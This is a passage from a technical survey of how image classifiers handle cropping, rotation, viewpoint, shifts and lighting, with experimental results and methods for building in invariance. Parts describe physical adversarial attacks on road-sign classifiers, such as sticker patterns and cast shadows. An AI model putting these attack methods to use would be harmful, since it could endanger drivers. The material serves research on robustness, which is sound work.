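Cropping is a less obvious case than mirroring because it usually leaves the label correct. The usual method, random resized cropping, cuts out a random part of each training picture and enlarges it to the standard size. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet with different minimum crop sizes and averaged each result over 20 training runs. As they lowered the minimum from 100% of the picture to 8%, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. For 4.5% of the classes, they rejected the hypothesis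 that cropping had improved accuracy, at 95% confidence. For two newer designs, the figures were 1.0% and 0.1%.

The harm can persist when developers reuse a network for another task. The researchers kept the trained networks fixed and added a new final layer to classify species in iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. Cropping during the original training on ImageNet reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

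They explain this by the difference in range described above. A small crop might still show enough of one object to justify its label but not enough of another, so cropping adds uninformative pictures of certain classes to the training set. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also found uneven effects from weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and doesn't alter the pictures.

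Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that ImageNet's labels account for much of the reported harm. ImageNet allows only one correct answer per picture, even when several are reasonable, and it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When the researchers rescored the networks with labels that human annotators had checked and that allow more than one answer, the average drop in accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. The most striking example of harm was "barn spider", and it was largely a labelling problem. In their experiments, accuracy on that class fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the new ones it was highest with the strongest cropping.

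Some real errors remained, and Kirichenko and colleagues attribute them to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but is still labeled "car" in training. A network trained on enough such crops labels pictures of wheels "car". Among the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between closely related objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, and 16% involved classes that are nearly impossible to tell apart. The remaining 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

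This suggests a remedy. Balestriero and colleagues had tried to help the harmed classes by no longer cropping their pictures, but accuracy on those classes fell just as before. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this fails because the crops of cars do the damage, not the crops of wheels. They reduced the cropping for the 50 classes that the network had begun to predict wrongly most often, and obtained these accuracies:

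| Cropping in training | All 1,000 classes | The 50 worst-affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong, for every class** | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| **Mild, for every class** | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| **None for the harmed classes, strong for the rest** | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| **Reduced for the 50 classes predicted wrongly, strong for the rest** | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The targeted policy recovered almost half of what mild cropping achieved on the harmed classes and lost only about 0.1 points overall. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the question to methods that blend training pictures.

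Augmentation is only one source of inequality between classes. In *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) found that, under ordinary training, cropping widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes by 1 point or less on four smaller datasets and narrowed it by 3 points on ImageNet. They then gave more weight during training to classes with low accuracy. For the worst tenth of classes, this raised accuracy from 53.6% to 56.4% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, but only from 35.9% to 36.7% on ImageNet.

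Jiang and colleagues mention road signs as an application in which every class matters. None of these experiments used sign classifiers, but the overlap is easy to imagine with signs. A crop of the right half of a speed-limit sign shows a 0 whether the limit is 30 or 80. A much smaller crop of a stop sign may still show the red background and part of the word "STOP".

### The gap between people and models

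Someone who attacks a classifier with glasses or stickers needs a change that people ignore on that kind of object but that alters the model's answer. If H(x) is the set of changes that people ignore for image *x*, and M(x) is the set that leave the model's answer the same, the attacker needs a change that is in H(x) but not in M(x). A change that is in M(x) but not in H(x), such as one that turns a 3 into a 5 for people but not for the model, exploits excessive invariance instead. To use such a change on a road sign, a vandal would have to alter what drivers read, so drivers would be more likely to notice.

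The contents of H(x) depend on the object. Glasses on a face or a sticker on a sign look ordinary, but a sticker on someone's forehead would attract attention. People must find the change normal, not just recognise the person or sign despite it. Sharif and colleagues give the example of heavy make-up, which can defeat a bank's cameras but makes bystanders suspicious.

Eykholt and colleagues built both conditions into their attack on signs. To keep the pattern within H(x), they confined it to areas shaped like graffiti, and they searched within those areas for a pattern that would change the classifier's answer. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the target classifier gave the researchers' chosen wrong answer in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. This is strong evidence that a pattern outside M(x) existed. Their case that people would ignore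 it is weaker, since it rests on how common graffiti is. A direct test would show the altered sign to drivers who don't know about the experiment.

It also matters whether ordinary stickers of the same size fool the same classifier. If they do, it never learned to tolerate stickers, and a more varied training set might help a great deal. If they don't, M(x) already contains most stickers, and the attacker has found an exception. Adding ordinary graffiti to the training pictures might then do little, because it would mostly teach the classifier to tolerate stickers it already tolerates.

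The only man with glasses tests this argument. If the conjecture about him is right, the ten-person network responded strongly to glasses, which people ignore, but the response raised the score of his own name, so the smaller frames did not hide him. The gap therefore has to be defined by whether the answer changes, because a strong response alone does not help an attacker. The gap also varies from person to person within one network, since frames of the same size hid his two colleagues almost every time.

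A developer might try to make the classifier resist stickers by having it ignore more changes, but a change that is safe to ignore on one sign may matter on another. A classifier that ignored every dark stroke would be safer against stickers on a stop sign, but it would also ignore the stroke that distinguishes a speed limit of 80 from one of 30.

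## How well do classifiers withstand rotation, new viewpoints and new lighting?

A classifier's accuracy on rotated images depends partly on whether the rotation is random or chosen to cause an error. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated and shifted handwritten digits by small amounts. Their network classified 94% of the digits correctly when the rotation and shift were random. The researchers then tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on every digit, and the network classified only 26% of the digits correctly under all of them.

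### Average, worst case and search

The invented numbers below show how such figures can differ. Each entry is the probability a two-class network assigns to the correct label of an image at a given tilt, so an entry under 0.5 is an error.

| Image | −30° | −15° | Upright | +15° | +30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| **B** | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
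| **C** | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **D** | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The network gets all four images right when they are upright. Over all tilts, it is right in 17 of 20 cases, so its average accuracy is 85%. Its worst-case accuracy is only 25%, because it gets only image A right at every tilt.

An adversary may not find every failure. Suppose he starts from the upright picture, moves to whichever neighbouring tilt has the lower probability, and stops when neither neighbour is lower. On C he goes from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.40 and finds the error. On B he goes to +15°, where both neighbours have higher probabilities, and never reaches the error at −30°. He gets stuck on D in the same way. The network's accuracy under this search is 75%, so a developer who relied on it would badly overestimate the worst-case accuracy. The grid of five tilts can also miss an error, for example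 one at 22°, so its figure of 25% is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy.

The average suits a camera that meets tilts by chance, and the worst case suits an opponent who can choose them. Fawzi and Frossard, in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, a paper from 2016, define the average through the network's confidence:

μ(x) = E[ p(correct label | t(x)) ]

Here *t* is a random transformation drawn from a distribution the tester chooses, and E is the average over the draws. If the five tilts above are equally likely, μ is 0.84 for A and 0.68 for D, and the mean over the four images is about 0.73. A tester who considers 30-degree tilts rare would give them less weight and get a higher score from the same network.

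By Fawzi and Frossard's bound, about 740 random images are enough to estimate this average to within 0.05 of the true score with 95% probability, however many numbers it takes to describe a transformation. An exhaustive search needs far more images as that count grows. The position and orientation of a solid object take six numbers, so a grid with 31 values for each would have about 890 million points.

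Fawzi and Frossard therefore also sample the failures directly. Their program moves at random through the possible transformations, mostly sampling those that are both plausible and likely to cause an error. It found many errors even in a digit network with a high average score of 0.96 under mild distortions. The network classified some mildly distorted images of a 2 as 7, 8 or 3. Better accuracy on ordinary test images did not necessarily improve the score either. On a smaller network, a training technique called dropout cut the test error from 1.26% to 0.88%, but the score stayed at 0.90.

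### Small rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width and height. Such changes would hardly ever lead a person to choose a different label. They tested ordinary networks on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Rotation and shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
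|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| **One random choice** | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| **Found by following the gradient** | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| **Worst of ten random choices** | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| **Worst on the whole grid** | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Even with 200 steps and full access to the network, the gradient search did slightly less damage on CIFAR-10 than a single random transformation. Gradients work very well when an attacker can change every pixel a little, but here the attacker controls only three numbers, the angle and two shifts, and the loss rises and falls many times as they change. The search climbs to the nearest peak and stops there, and that peak is often a low one, as with image B. On MNIST, the loss had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. A grid search avoids both problems because, with only three numbers to vary,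 it can cover the whole range.

An attacker who sees only the network's answers can try ten random small rotations of each image and keep any that causes an error. This cuts accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 48%. One random rotation leaves accuracy at 63.4%, so if every image were equally likely to be misclassified on each try, ten tries would leave only about 1% (0.634¹⁰). The failures must therefore be concentrated on certain images, while the network classifies others correctly under almost any small rotation.

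The errors persisted even when rotation no longer pushed a picture's corners out of the frame. The researchers placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and trained networks on these pictures, but accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 73.6% to 15.4% on the grid. Resistance to one kind of harmless change evidently doesn't carry over to another, since networks trained to resist faint pixel noise did no better than ordinary ones overall and did much worse on MNIST, with 1.2% accuracy on the grid.

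### A shift of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, fixed a change of one pixel in advance rather than searching for a harmful change. They applied it to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how often the top answer of six well-known networks changed.

The result depended on how they made the shift. In one version, they cut a square out of the photograph, as developers do in training, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. This changed the answer for 5% to 14% of the pictures, for the networks with published figures. In another version, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed 11% to 29% of the answers. The lower range is the fairer estimate for normal use, because most training pictures don't have a black surround. Even that range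 is high, given that nobody could tell the original and shifted pictures apart.

Azulay and Weiss trace the failure to subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some positions, such as every second one, to save computation. Without subsampling, the shift should in theory not affect the output of several of these networks, because convolution is equivariant to shifts and they average over all positions before the final layer. Suppose a detector for a cat's ear returns 1 at the ear's position and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer keeps only the even positions. An ear at position 10 adds 1 to the total. After a shift of one pixel, the ear is at position 11, which the layer discards, and the total is 0.

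A less sharply tuned detector solves this. If it returns 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at the three positions centered on the ear, an ear at position 10 adds 1 to the sum. An ear at position 11 also adds 1, with 0.5 from position 10 and 0.5 from position 12. In general, by the sampling theorem from signal processing, the layer must sample at least twice as often as the highest frequency in the signal. Azulay and Weiss prove that the sum over positions is then invariant to shifts. Modern networks sample far too sparsely to meet this condition. According to Azulay and Weiss, InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is sure to leave its features unchanged.

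Training on shifted pictures helps less than one might expect, because the networks learn to tolerate shifts only in pictures that resemble the training set. This is a second reason shifts cause errors, besides the position-dependent final layers that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues blame. These networks are old now, but *Lost in Translation* (2024) states in its subtitle that modern networks still struggle with small realistic transformations.

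### Familiar objects in strange poses

A new viewpoint is a harder test than a shift because it brings new surfaces into view. A fair test of invariance uses uncommon viewpoints, but not ones from which nobody could recognize the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) calls the latter accidental viewpoints and gives the example of a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure. Its example of an uncommon view is a cushion seen from an odd side.

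In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, in random positions and orientations on a plain background. The network Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the ordinary views correctly, but in random poses its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. It mislabelled a school bus when the bus was on its side or very close to the camera. The researchers confirmed some of the failures with real photographs from the internet.

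Part of the failure behind the 3% figure comes from how small the object looked, not from its pose, because many of the random positions put it far from the camera and the correct answers cluster at short distances. But turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network got right could also cause an error. Ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every angle, caused far fewer errors.

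Alcorn and colleagues also report that over 99% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 fooled two other ImageNet networks. This is weak evidence of transfer if those networks also fail on nearly all random poses, because they would then share most of these errors anyway. It is more informative that 75.5% of the poses fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different image collection.

Results from computer models may not hold for photographs. ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, provides a check with 50,000 photographs of household objects. Paid workers took them at home, following instructions about which room to use, how to turn each object, and what angle to hold the phone at. Six networks trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, for the classes the two share. For one of the networks, accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best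 and worst rotations and by about 15 points between the best and worst camera angles. The choice of room also made a difference of about 15 points, so the overall drop does not measure the effect of viewpoint alone.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) also objects that the networks are meant for pictures of one object, but the test showed them whole scenes, often with several objects. A network that names a chair behind the teapot is therefore marked wrong. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that ImageNet's pictures are less cluttered than ObjectNet's, and recommends accepting the name of any object in the picture as correct. The loss of 40 to 45 points therefore overstates the effect of pose and viewpoint. But these objections do not explain why the same network does so much worse on some rotations than on others.

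ViewFool searches for bad viewpoints of real objects instead of sampling them. It first builds a neural radiance field, a network that learns from several photographs of an object how to draw it from new angles. It then looks for a whole distribution *p* of viewpoints *v* that gives a high value of

E[ L(f(x_v), y) ] + λ H(p)

where x_v is the picture from viewpoint *v*, L is the loss for the correct label *y*, and H is the entropy, which is larger the more spread out the viewpoints are. The constant λ sets how much the spread counts. Without the entropy term the search could settle on one exact angle that a real camera would almost never hit, or that fails only because of a flaw in the drawing. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) still faults ViewFool for finding too little variety among the viewpoints that cause errors.

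### Has scale closed the gap?

Alcorn's networks learned from about 1.2 million pictures. Later models learned from hundreds of millions or billions, often with text attached, and these pictures may have shown objects from far more angles. For a while, the larger training sets seemed to make little difference. *Objaverse* (2022) tested versions of CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, on computer-drawn objects in random orientations and concluded that the models were "strongly overfit to standard views".

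*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful comparison because it tested people and machines on the same objects, both upright and rotated. They chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. The machines included networks built only for vision and vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words.

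| Viewer | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| **People, unlimited time** | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| **Five vision networks, average** | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| **GPT-4o** | 100 | 84.8 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 100 | 97.7 |

The test is harder for machines than random poses would be. The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, although it fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. The five vision networks scored 80% on the pictures that EfficientNet got right and 54% on the rest. Weighted by how often EfficientNet fails on random poses, their score would be roughly 76%, still far below that of people.

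More training pictures did not help the vision networks. The best one was trained on 3.6 billion pictures and scored 70%. But Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about one percentage point of the human score on the same test pictures, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%. A general model can therefore recognise common objects in odd poses about as well as a person, at least when choosing between two names. Other large models of the same period scored much lower, so size alone does not explain this result.

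Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion after testing 21 vision-language models. They moved, rotated and resized objects and asked the models to pick the right name from 90 options. When the objects were rotated, GPT-4o was right 29.8% of the time and 18 of the models were right less than 10% of the time. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to the component that converts the image network's output into a form the language model can use.

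These numbers deserve less weight than Ollikka's. The main results include no accuracy for unaltered pictures, so we can't tell how much of the failure is due to rotation. Two unrelated models, InternVL-Mono and Llama 3.2 11B, have identical values for all eight accuracies, which suggests a mistake in the table. The robustness scores are also easy to misread, because they measure how consistently a model behaves across all versions of a picture. A model that always gives the same wrong answer can get a perfect score, and Phi3-Vision scores 100 on rotated objects while naming 1.8% of them correctly.

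Newer tests measure skills related to recognition rather than recognition itself. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), a model sees two photographs of a scene and must determine how the camera moved between them. Swapping the photographs should reverse the answer, which is a simple case of equivariance. GPT-5, the best model tested, reversed its answer in 59.7% of 300 cases, when guessing would give 50%. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked models how far along a task was and found that most did substantially worse when the pictures to compare came from different camera positions. Small and medium-sized models declined the most, so scale seems to help, though even GPT-5 improved only modestly across views when prompted to reason first.

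The recognition results come from models from 2024 or earlier, all of which have been replaced by better ones. One of those older models already matched people, so it would be wrong to say that current systems cannot recognise a bus on its side. The 2026 tests still show failures in relating one view to another, but a sign reader doesn't need that skill to name a sign.

### The same object under different light

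A test of lighting alone must keep the object and camera fixed and change only the light. Adini, Moses and Ullman ran such a test on faces and found that moving the lamp from left to right could change the pixels more than changing the person did. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their 30 objects under bright, medium and dark lighting, with the main light always directly overhead.

For each object, the researchers calculated the largest difference in accuracy between any two of the three light levels. The median was 2.29 percentage points, and they concluded that accuracy is low in any light. That conclusion is sound, but the test is a poor measure of how well the network tolerates changes in lighting. The network was right only about 3% of the time in random poses, so poor light could lower its accuracy by only a few points, and a difference of 2.29 points is large relative to 3%. Using the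 same three light levels on the ordinary views, where accuracy was 83%, would have been a better test. The researchers also kept the light in one place, and a moving light is harder for the network to handle.

A cast shadow is even harder to handle because it adds an edge that isn't part of the sign. Trees and poles cast shadows on road signs, and drivers read the signs without noticing the shadows. In a simple model, a shadow multiplies the brightness of every pixel in a region by a factor *k* between 0 and 1 and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. If *k* is 0.5, a white area with a brightness of 0.9 drops to 0.45, a far larger change than the faint noise that most defences assume.

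Shadow attacks on sign classifiers exploit this. The attacker looks for the region whose darkening raises the classifier's loss the most, then blocks the light so that a shadow of that shape falls there. The search resembles those for rotation and pose, since six numbers describe the three corners of a triangular shadow and the attacker can try random values instead of using gradients. Unlike a printed pattern, a shadow leaves nothing on the sign and looks ordinary. But it needs direct light from the right side and drifts as the sun moves, so the attacker has to stay nearby or choose the hour. Such shadows can also fall on signs by accident, so the classifier's average accuracy under natural shadows is worth measuring too.

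### Faces in good and bad photographs

Passport photos show a neutral expression from the front in even light, while surveillance cameras record people who are looking down, turning away or walking out of the sun. Testers call passport-style pictures cooperative and surveillance pictures uncontrolled. A single accuracy figure that combines the two doesn't show how well a system performs on either kind.

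Error rates on passport photographs and uncontrolled pictures can be compared fairly only at the same match threshold. A threshold chosen for passport photographs produces more false non-matches on uncontrolled pictures, and relaxing it lets more strangers match. If a supplier quotes the false non-match rate for uncontrolled pictures at a relaxed threshold and the false match rate for passport photographs at a strict one, the system cannot achieve both rates at the same threshold.

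Poor lighting can also cause false matches directly, as it did when Adini and her co-authors compared photographs pixel by pixel. Trained networks are much better than pixel comparison at ignoring differences in lighting, but it is still worth checking whether strangers photographed by the same camera at the same hour match each other more often than strangers photographed in different places. Blur and low resolution can cause false matches too, because they remove detail that distinguishes people, and invariance cannot restore it.

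### How people do on the same tests

Pose hardly affects how well people recognize ordinary objects when they have enough time. People in Ollikka's experiment took about two seconds per picture and scored 98.9% on the rotated objects. On ObjectNet, human accuracy was about 95% in a preliminary test with seven people, and many of the pictures that people consistently got wrong showed the object from an angle that hid what it was.

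People need time to recognize rotated objects reliably. When Ollikka and colleagues showed each picture for only 40 milliseconds and then covered it with flickering noise, people got 90.2% of the upright objects right but only 69.8% of the rotated ones, close to the vision networks' 67.1%. With 150 milliseconds, people got 88.4% of the rotated objects right. The brain evidently keeps processing the picture after the first glance, whereas these networks pass each picture through a fixed series of layers once and then answer. The researchers suggest that signals may loop back within the visual system or that people may gather evidence over time, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

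The vision networks and people in a hurry had similar scores but made different mistakes. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, while people failed on different ones. All the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but people could tell from its overall shape that it wasn't one. People had more difficulty with a jellyfish, because its outline could pass for a lampshade when seen for 40 milliseconds, but the networks recognised it by its markings.

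Pose usually makes little difference to how well people recognize things, but faces are the exception. In *Generalization to novel images in upright and inverted faces*, Moses, Ullman and Edelman (1996) found that volunteers recognized upright faces almost perfectly under new lighting and from new viewpoints, but did clearly worse when the faces were upside down. A machine may handle upside-down faces better than people do. If its detector can still find the eyes and mouth, the alignment step turns the face upright before passing it to the network, so the rotation barely affects accuracy.

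Those volunteers had also learned the faces beforehand. Someone who knows a face has seen it tired and laughing, in bright and dim light, and has had the chance to learn which differences to ignore. A border officer checking a passport has only one photograph of a stranger, and can't know whether a difference between the photograph and the traveller is due to lighting, ageing or the traveller being a different person.

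## How can invariance be built in, trained in or proved?

A developer who wants a classifier to ignore quarter-turns can design the network so that a quarter-turn cannot change its answer. The developer can also turn each picture upright before classifying it, or train on turned pictures and hope that the network learns to ignore the turns. Only some of these methods guarantee that the answer stays the same, and an answer that stays the same can still be wrong.

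### Filters in four orientations

Convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. For example, a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1 and 1 in the top row and −1 and −1 in the bottom row responds strongly where a bright area lies above a dark one. On a patch with brightness 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, it gives 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. Rotating the patch a quarter-turn clockwise moves the bright pixels to the right column, where the same filter gives 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

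Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, apply every filter in all four orientations. The responses to the two patches are then:

| Bright side of the filter | Top | Right | Bottom | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original patch** | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Patch after the quarter-turn** | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The turned patch gives the same four numbers, each moved one place along. This property is called equivariance. Filters in later layers have separate weights for the four orientations, and turning such a filter rotates its weights and moves them one place along. Cohen and Welling prove that every layer built this way stays equivariant. A last step produces invariance by combining the values for the four orientations, for example by taking their maximum, which is 2 for both patches. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) places this pooling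 step in the final layer of a network for tissue images, which have no right way up.

Pooling over orientations too early loses information. Once the network stops recording how each stroke is turned, later layers can't detect whether two strokes are turned correctly relative to each other. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network had an error of 5.03%. The version that pooled over orientations after every layer reached 3.21%, and the version that pooled only at the end reached 2.28%.

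Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights about the same. Each layer then has twice as many input and output feature maps, so it does about four times as many multiplications. The method also helped on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually upright. Building in rotations and mirror images cut the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%. When training also included shifted and mirrored pictures, the error fell from 5.61% to 4.94%.

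In theory, invariance also reduces the number of training pictures a network needs. Sokolić and colleagues prove that invariance to *T* transformations can shrink the gap between training error and test error by a factor of up to √T. For the four quarter-turns, that factor is at most 2, and only if the turned copies are far enough apart in pixel space.

The guarantee covers quarter-turns and mirror images, but not a tilt of 10 degrees. A developer of a road-sign classifier should leave out the final pooling, because a network invariant to quarter-turns would confuse "turn right" with "ahead only". Without that pooling, the network can still use each filter in every orientation and learn which orientation matters for which sign.

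### Blurring before throwing positions away

Subsampling breaks equivariance to shifts, as Azulay and Weiss found. Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) illustrates this with the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common layer, takes the larger value in each successive pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is shifted by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

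Zhang splits the layer into two operations. The first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping ones, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and does no harm. The second keeps every second value, which causes the damage. Zhang therefore blurs the sequence between the two operations, replacing each value with a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. Subsampling then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75 four times for the shifted one. The values still differ, but both sets now add up to 3, whereas without the blur they added up to 2 and 4.

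On ImageNet, the strongest of three blurs raised by 2.1 percentage points the share of pictures that ResNet-50 classified the same way after two different shifts. Doubling the number of layers raised that share by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although one might expect blurring to destroy useful detail.

The improvement is limited because the sampling theorem applies to linear systems, and Azulay and Weiss point out that a network's nonlinear steps can bring back the fine detail that the blur removed. On pictures unlike the training set, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing an anti-aliased network's answer.

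*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes a layer that chooses which positions to keep by comparing their values. In Zhang's example, the layer would compare the values at the even places (0, 1, 0, 1) with those at the odd places (1, 1, 1, 1) and keep the set with the larger values. After a shift the two sets swap places, and the layer still keeps the four ones. Blurring is therefore unnecessary for invariance, though it still helps accuracy. The invariance is exact for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite edge, but when a real camera moves, new scenery enters the frame instead.

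### Turning the picture to a standard pose

Canonicalisation leaves the classifier alone and changes the picture. Face alignment is one example. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, use large pretrained models to do it for any kind of object. Their method, FoCal, generates many versions of the picture, scores each with an energy function *E* that should be low for typical-looking pictures, and classifies the version with the lowest energy:

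t* = the *t* that minimises E(t(x)), and the answer is f(t*(x))

The energy has two parts. CLIP measures how clearly the picture matches one of a list of category names. Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures, measures how ordinary the picture looks. The software adds noise to the picture and checks how well the generator predicts that noise, because its predictions are better for familiar kinds of pictures.

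Suppose FoCal tries eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. An upright chair and the same chair on its side produce the same eight candidates in a different order, apart from some blurring and lost corners. The same candidate therefore has the lowest energy, and the classifier gets the same picture both times. This holds for any energy function, including a bad one. If the energy were lowest for upside-down chairs, the system would turn every chair upside down and might misclassify all of them consistently.

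The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. ViT is a transformer network for images.

| Classifier | Upright, alone | Upright, with FoCal | Randomly rotated, alone | Randomly rotated, with FoCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| **ViT** | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| **CLIP** | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 |

FoCal lowers accuracy on upright pictures because it sometimes turns them away from upright. If accuracy on the upright eighth of the rotated test matches accuracy on the upright test, FoCal is worth using only when at least 20% to 35% of the pictures are rotated, depending on the classifier, and few road signs are rotated. A system could first check whether a picture needs turning. In a preliminary experiment, Singhal and colleagues told upright from rotated pictures with 95% accuracy.

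To handle changes in viewpoint, FoCal uses TRELLIS, a program that builds a 3D model from one photograph and draws it from other angles. On computer-drawn objects, accuracy for the worst viewpoints rose from 12% to 62%. On video frames of real objects, it rose from 5.7% to 49.5%, but the researchers had picked frames where the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.3, so almost any change was likely to help. Rotating those frames at random raised accuracy to 38.8%. Always using one fixed view of the TRELLIS model raised it to 45.9%, so choosing the view by energy added only 3.6 points.

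A new viewpoint also removes the guarantee, because the program has to invent the surfaces that the photograph doesn't show. A plausible guess is good enough for the back of a chair, but a face with a guessed cheek may not match any real person.

FoCal's gains were smaller for changes in lighting. It raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average under colour shifts and by 4.1 under contrast changes, but methods trained specifically to correct colour did better at that task. FoCal has to generate, score and classify every candidate, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates. When several properties vary at once, even an efficient search typically needs 50 to 100 candidates per picture.

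### Training on changed pictures

Random augmentation needs no special architecture and adds almost no computation when the classifier is in use. Moskalev and colleagues compared it with built-in invariance on digits rotated by quarter-turns. Accuracy was almost the same, at 94.0% with augmentation and 94.6% with invariance built in. But the augmented network's scores changed a great deal when a digit was rotated, and it relied on different parts of the digit in each orientation, so it had in effect learned four separate ways to recognise a 3. They also found that this learned invariance quickly weakened when the pictures differed from the training set.

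They also tried adding a penalty to the loss for any change in the scores:

loss = L(f(x), y) + ν · ½ ‖f(x) − f(t(x))‖²

where ν sets the weight of the penalty. The scores then hardly changed under rotation, but accuracy fell to 87.9%. A network can reduce this penalty by responding less to everything, and Moskalev and colleagues show that training does push it that way. It becomes less sensitive to rotation, but also to the differences between digits.

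Shao and colleagues prove that augmentation can harm accuracy even when every changed picture has the right label. Suppose a simple model can recognise all upright cars, but not upside-down ones too. If it is trained on both, it may learn to recognise upside-down cars, which don't appear in natural pictures, but fail on some upright ones. A better algorithm would track which pictures are natural and prioritise them.

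Random changes also rarely include the ones that matter most. If 5% of the permitted rotations fool the network on some picture, one random rotation finds such a case 5% of the time. Worst-of-*k* training draws *k* random changes, computes the loss for each, and updates the weights using only the largest:

minimise over θ: Σ max { L(f(t₁(x)), y), …, L(f(tₖ(x)), y) }

With *k* = 10, the chance of finding a harmful rotation in that example rises to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Computing a gradient takes about twice as long as classifying a picture, so each update takes about four times as long as usual. Engstrom and colleagues, whose grid of rotations and shifts defeated ordinary networks, trained networks on the worst of ten choices. These networks were more accurate on that grid than networks trained with random augmentation, but this doesn't prove that they classify pictures correctly at untested rotations.

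Training against bad viewpoints works the same way but needs a 3D model of each object. A program searches for the viewpoints with the highest loss, as ViewFool does, and the network then trains on images rendered from those viewpoints. Each update to the network can change which viewpoints have the highest loss, so the search has to be repeated. Singhal and colleagues object that a developer must choose in advance which changes to train against, and must retrain an existing model for each new change. The resulting robustness is also weaker for classes with few training examples.

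### Learning how far a change may go

All these methods leave the developer to decide how much rotation to allow. Augerino, a method from 2020, learns the limit along with the network's weights. It averages the network's output over random rotations between −θ and θ, and adjusts θ by gradient descent. The loss includes a small term that favors a larger θ, because the classification loss alone would not widen the range. If the range becomes so wide that the network starts to confuse a 6 with a 9, the classification loss rises and gradient descent reduces θ.

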